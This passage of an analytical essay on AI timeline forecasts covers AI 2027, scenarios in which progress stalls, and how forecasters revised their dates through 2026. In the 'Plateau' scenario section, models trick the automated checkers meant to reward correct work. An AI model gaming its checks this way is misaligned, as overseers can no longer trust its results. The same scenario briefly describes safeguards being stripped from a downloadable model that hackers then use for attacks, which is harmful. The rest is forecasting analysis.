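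Many readers still took the title as a prediction. Ord complains that many media outlets reported a sharp forecast when the team had intended an illustration. The scenario's text may have contributed, since it described AI's progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". When the team published a new forecasting model, the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers compared the scenario's modal year with the new model's medians. The team called this comparison wrong in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

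Comparing a mode with a median can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. Someone who kept Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast could give 2028 as the most likely year in one interview and 2030 as the median in the next, and seem to have pushed their forecast back by two years.

Ord worries that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some people to dismiss the whole subject for this reason in 2027. One reader of his essay replied that a prominent forecaster may have a duty to warn of serious risks that could come much sooner than people expect, even if they probably won't. This is a good reason to write an early scenario, but its writers can still tell readers the odds. The team later said it was working on a second scenario, AI 2032, based on Lifland's median.

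Writers can leave stalls with specific dates out of a most likely scenario if they state alongside it how many stalls they expect and how likely progress is to be that fast. In the five-year example, the scenario would run for five years without a stall. The writer would add that they give this pace a one-in-three chance, think at least one stall is likely, and expect reaching the same point to take six years.

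### Scenarios that include a stall

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), written in response to the AI 2027 team's call for alternative timelines, includes a stall. In it, models improve unusually fast after late 2024 because developers have taught them to reason before answering, which brings large gains for little extra compute. By the summer of 2025 these easy gains are running out, and new tariffs raise the cost of data centres by more than 13%.

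Models then keep improving at some things but not others. By spring 2027 reliability and time horizon are nearly solved, but about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and that share hardly changes afterward. AI research needs the intelligence that models lack, so AI contributes little to that research, and superintelligence still has not arrived when the story ends in 2035.

The economy still changes enormously. Companies have almost stopped hiring for knowledge work by the summer of 2027, and general-purpose robots go on sale in the winter of 2028–2029. By the end of 2029, unemployment in the United States has reached 25% and the economy is growing by 20% a year. Transformative AI is well under way despite a lasting plateau in intelligence. This is a useful warning to planners that AI can cause mass unemployment even if a stall rules out superintelligence.

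The authors did not claim to predict the future exactly, and one of them later called the limit on intelligence plausible but far from certain. By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. METR concluded that AI had helped Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a story in which AI research stays hard to automate until at least 2027. High scores in mathematics are weaker evidence against the story, because its authors expected models to surpass everyone at tasks with checkable answers.

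A reader of *A Medium Scenario* thought the most likely outcome was a variation in which language models plateau short of general intelligence and someone then builds superintelligence by an unrelated method, perhaps in 1, 10 or 100 years. That prediction includes a stall but gives almost no indication of when it would end, which is what a planner most needs to know.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In these scenarios, AI progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. A government can use them to check whether a policy would still make sense in 2030 at each level of capability, without guessing what would cause a stall.

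Scenarios that describe a single end year represent temporary stalls poorly. Suppose AI stops improving for two of the five years before 2030 and keeps its usual pace in the other three. It makes 60% of the expected progress, the same as if it had improved 40% more slowly throughout. A planner would probably classify the stall as slower progress, but the outlook after 2030 could be very different from that of steady slow progress, because AI that has come out of a stall may already be improving at full speed again. Similarly, a stall still under way in 2030 could end in 2031 or continue for decades.

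*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, deals with this problem more directly. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings, that differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one organisation dominates. In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training text, and models learn to trick the automated checkers that are supposed to reward correct work. A trade war and a weak economy discourage investors. By late 2026 progress at the frontier has levelled off, although smaller and cheaper models keep getting better.

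In early 2027 the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and an AI winter begins. In the other, the run succeeds, and within four months another developer matches the result and lets anyone download its model. Outsiders remove the safeguards, and hackers use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments.

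Both endings follow from the same stall, so nobody in the story could have known from past progress whether it would last. This makes "Plateau" the most useful of these scenarios for someone preparing for a stall. Governments that assume AI has stopped improving will be unprepared if progress resumes. In the second ending, policymakers treat the first breakthrough as an isolated success, and few people act on a later warning to improve cybersecurity.

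The centre chose its scenarios partly to be varied and thought-provoking, so that policymakers could test their plans against them. Its inclusion of a plateau scenario is therefore not evidence that a plateau is likely. That scenario's dates have already proved wrong, because frontier progress and investment were both continuing in late 2026. But the obstacles it describes could still appear later.

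### Planning over a wide range of dates

Ord advises against planning around any single date. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anybody to be confident in a narrow range, and that individual forecasters tend to have wide ranges. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100.

He divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms to show what a single date leaves out. The forecast gives a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to later terms combined. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability.

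Ord applies this to writing a new book, which would take about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so he reduces the book's expected value by 20%, which is seldom enough to rule out a good project. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for AI's arrival. He also advises people planning for later dates to depend less on today's politicians and leading companies, since both may have changed by 2035.

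One commenter agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still prepare for early dates. The commenter's reasons were that early arrival is more dangerous, that the near future is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. Ord also supports putting some extra weight on early dates, as a hedge. People with identical forecasts can therefore make different plans. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists it as a common mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

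A broad forecast allows for stalls but doesn't describe them. That is enough for deciding whether to start a five-year project, because only the date matters. It is less helpful to an official deciding what to do in the second year of a stall, when investors are leaving and some experts think AI has reached its limit. A story like "Plateau" is more useful to that official, even if they give it only a small probability.

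### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

Some forecasts allow for technical stalls but leave out pauses that people choose. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If such a forecast gives a 50% chance by a certain year, and there is a 20% chance that a law or agreement will delay AI beyond that year, the overall chance is 40%.

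Alexander's forecast has a similar condition. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His modal scenario has it arriving in 2031, three years before his median. These figures assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. Yet he thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. He thinks such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

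Many such pauses would come too late to delay AGI, because he expects AI to pass that point some years after AGI arrives. But a 15% chance of a pause that begins before AGI and lasts beyond 2045 would move his median from 2034 to about 2038, a shift larger than the gap between his median and his modal scenario.

In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo said he had assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI by more than a year, though he hoped they would. He had not examined this assumption closely because he was mostly arguing with people whose dates differed from his by decades. The company pauses of 2026 have so far lasted days to weeks, well under a year. Cotra included regulation and companies' concern for their reputation among the many things that might slow progress, so her forecast already gave some probability to deliberate delay. Anyone who compares her forecast with one that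 assumes full speed will overestimate how much the two forecasters disagree about the technology.

The scenarios barely cover pauses that delay transformative AI. In one ending of AI 2027 the leading company slows down, but only after its systems have overtaken human researchers. The stall in *A Medium Scenario* comes from technical limits, and the one in "Plateau" comes from technical limits and a lack of money. A government considering a pause cannot take the pause's length from any of these scenarios. It also should not treat a forecast date that assumes full-speed progress as fixed, since its own decision could change when transformative AI arrives.

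## How forecasters have revised their dates

Forecasters who overreact to short slowdowns and accelerations will often have to reverse their revisions, while those who react too little will revise repeatedly in the same direction as they catch up with the evidence. Checking for these patterns works best with the probability that something will happen by a fixed date, because a median date can move later just from time passing. For example, if transformative AI had the same chance of arriving every year, the median would move one year later for each year it didn't arrive.

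A new date also revises an old one only if both are for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, forecasts dates for three milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. The project uses "AGI" for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

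### The longer forecasts of 2025

Many people moved their dates earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, they moved their dates to later than they had been before those models, as Wiblin (2026) recounted in January.

Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research published his revision in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 appeared. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Progress that year had been somewhat faster than usual, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. But Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would already have an eight-hour horizon, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Several very large training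 runs had not produced the jump he thought possible, and he suspected that most of the year's speedup came from a single model, o3.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one disappointing release. He replied on Redwood Research's blog (2025) that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, which had only prompted him to write up his views on the year. The size of his revision was also reasonable. His odds of automation by the start of 2029 fell from 1:3 to about 1:6, which is right if a year like 2025 was half as likely in futures where automation arrives by then as in futures where it doesn't.

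He underestimated progress over the following year. He thought the horizon would double about every 170 days, which would have taken it from GPT-5's level to about 11 hours by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to press reports of METR's November update, the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Greenblatt had also given about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Reaching a working month by the start of 2028 would take 5.8 more doublings, or one about every three and a half months. That is close to the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, so the outcome now looks roughly as likely as not. His 15% may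 still be about right, because he expected full automation of research engineering to come perhaps two years after AI could complete month-long benchmark tasks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made larger revisions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates below, except for those in the last row, which were calculated by subtracting the year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

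| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo first revised his date in February 2025, following an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real job. He suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had made him more willing to accept their argument. In September 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the main reason for his later date was an improved forecasting model.

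He also cited a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster. He had heard AI company staff say that AI was doubling their overall pace, and the study made him doubt them. He reasoned that if AI was still barely speeding up research, a large speedup was probably further away. Lifland said he moved to 2033 because of corrections to the team's model and the same study, and to 2035 because of early results from the team's next model.

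A stall explains very little of these revisions. In 2025 the ECI stayed on trend and the time horizon grew faster than before, but the wait in Kokotajlo's median forecast almost doubled, from two and a half years to nearly five. He and Lifland had mostly changed their minds about how much progress AGI requires and how much existing systems were helping researchers.

The forecasters' revisions were not independent. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and Lifland's work influenced Kokotajlo's earlier revision. Revisions in the same direction are weaker evidence when the forecasters have influenced one another.

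In the September interview, Kokotajlo also gave a 10–20% chance that AI progress would hit a long plateau. He put the chance of AGI within ten years at 80–90%, so he apparently saw a plateau as the main way it could take longer. Few forecasters state the probability of a plateau separately, although it largely determines how much probability a forecast gives to late dates.

### The supposed move to 2034

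*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 12 October 2026) says that Kokotajlo changed his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both years are wrong, as Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 appeared and December 2030 in January 2026.

The error probably began when the AI Futures Project launched its new model. The model's website originally showed results with Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers reported these results as Kokotajlo's view. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave 2034 as a possible date for superintelligence, which is a more demanding milestone than AGI.

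The AI Futures Project published no timelines update between August and Voss's article. In the same month, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. A reader who relied on Voss would have thought Kokotajlo was becoming more cautious, when he had been moving his dates earlier for months.

### The shorter forecasts of 2026

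The project began to shorten its forecasts on 2 April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They gave four reasons. They had switched to METR's revised version of the time horizon and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, both down from 5.5. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. Roughly a third of his revision therefore came from a judgment about one model, the kind of reaction Greenblatt's reader had worried about.

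Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had the same experience. In January he published an explanation of why so many people expected AGI later than they had a year before. By July he called it possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. According to 80,000 Hours, he now expected AGI about a year sooner. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and could just about imagine it in 2028. In July he moved both dates a year earlier.

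He gave five reasons. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year early, AI revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research. Claude Mythos had put capabilities about three months ahead of schedule. He had also withdrawn much of an earlier argument that progress depended on letting models think for longer and longer at increasing cost, after an analysis found that AI still completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. The time horizon's doubling every four months was not one of his reasons, because he had already expected it, and forecasters who move their dates earlier each time an expected trend continues are counting the same evidence twice.

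In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters described what else might change their dates. Clear signs that the time horizon was growing faster than exponentially would make the dates much earlier. Good data on "uplift", meaning how much faster programmers work with AI, would be more useful than the time horizon, and revenue might help too.

The August update used both uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The extra speed, which is the factor minus one, would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at his estimate of five months each, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. METR had found a range with a top of 1.2, though it thought the range was too low. If the factor were only 1.2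 in August, the milestone would arrive a year later.

The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that supported their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, up from about 65% in April. Their dates moved only slightly earlier. Some of them had not previously assumed full-speed development, so part of this shift may have come from a change in what they were forecasting.

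The largest revision came on 10 November. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic's pace had doubled. They calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027.

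The new date depends heavily on METR's central estimate that progress is now twice as fast. Kokotajlo's August median implied that in November the Superhuman AI Researcher was still roughly 26 months away at the old rate of progress. At twice that rate, it would arrive in December 2027. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, it would arrive in July 2028 and July 2027 respectively. These dates are somewhat too early because the August forecast already allowed for AI to speed up research, but they could be too late if the acceleration keeps growing.

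According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like this. Such a surprise should change a forecast greatly if the measurement is right, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. For example, if METR had an 80% chance of finding a doubled pace if the acceleration was real and a 5% chance if it was not, the finding would raise the probability that it was real from 4% to 40%. To become much more confident, forecasters would need other evidence, such as OpenAI's results or direct access to Anthropic's data.

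Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that people urgently need more and better evidence. Naam's figures on real research tasks also count against such an early date. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought many forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. Even so, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now going too far.

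### Predictions made in advance

In a forum discussion in 2025, Kokotajlo and sceptics including Ruthenis looked for evidence that would show which of them was wrong. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI coders by mid-2028. He agreed that he would lengthen his timelines significantly if the time horizon fell behind METR's trend, and proposed a fourfold rise within a year as a test. One sceptic expected a plateau and was more confident that the horizon would not grow 16-fold in two years. This sceptic would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued.

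Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the discussion began, had a time horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours in November 2025. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 16-fold rise in about 13 months. That estimate is less certain because METR's tasks barely reach that length, but Opus 4.6 had already achieved a 12-fold rise in a year. The result clearly favored Kokotajlo. Yet he spent most of 2025 lengthening his timelines while growth in the indicator he had agreed to watch never slowed.

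The other sceptical prediction fits Ruthenis's bear case better. Under this prediction, models might succeed at METR's eight-hour tasks within 21 months but still be unable to do a day of a software engineer's work reliably. The evidence on this is mixed. Naam's 12-minute estimate for OpenAI's real research tasks supports the sceptics. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, and companies would hardly pay so much for an agent that rarely completed useful work.

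Erdil's predictions cover a longer period. In the 2023 dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, he described a future he considered typical of his forecast. In it, AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and an AI laboratory would reach $30 billion in yearly revenue in about ten. The gold took 20 months. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so unless its sales fall sharply, its yearly revenue will pass $30 billion about three years after the dialogue.

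Both events therefore came about three times sooner than he suggested. If the rest of his forecast sped up by the same factor, his 40-year median for automating 99% of remote jobs would shrink to about 13 years, which was Cotra's median. But his late date came mostly from the possibility that scaling would fail to automate those jobs at all. The medals and software sales make that failure less likely but don't rule it out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can hold a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly.

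### Forecasting panels and Todd's scores

In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question adds harder requirements, such as assembling a model car, so the four-year difference is not a revision. Lifland's answer to the first question in 2020 was 2041.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later, partly because its definition is so demanding. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median year is 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

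Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on this panel, reached the same conclusion in October 2026, when he scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, though he found that what they expected in six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months.

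| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
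| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. The largest error concerned famous unsolved mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve one was about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a proof in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

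Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Todd thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output. Epoch found that forecasts for 2025 had overshot, but advised forecasters as a group not to revise much in response. Forecasters can therefore look too fast or too slow depending on which questions and months someone scores.

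Todd attributes his errors to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows sixfold in 18 months, while one that doubles every four months grows 23-fold. Someone who expected a rate midway between the two would have forecast a 12-fold rise, about half of what the faster trend produced. This was a sensible way to allow for a slowdown, even though none came.

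His other mistake was assuming that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts became more accurate.

These results are a good reason to raise estimates of the normal pace of progress, but they are weak evidence about long stalls. The forecasts were mostly wrong for the same reason, that progress stayed fast, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. If progress had stopped in mid-2025, the same forecasters would probably have looked too optimistic on almost every question.

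Even if stalls lasting several years began once a decade on average, there would be an 86% chance that none began in a given 18-month period. A forecaster who initially considered that rate and no long stalls at all equally likely should still give the once-a-decade rate a 46% chance after 18 months of fast progress.
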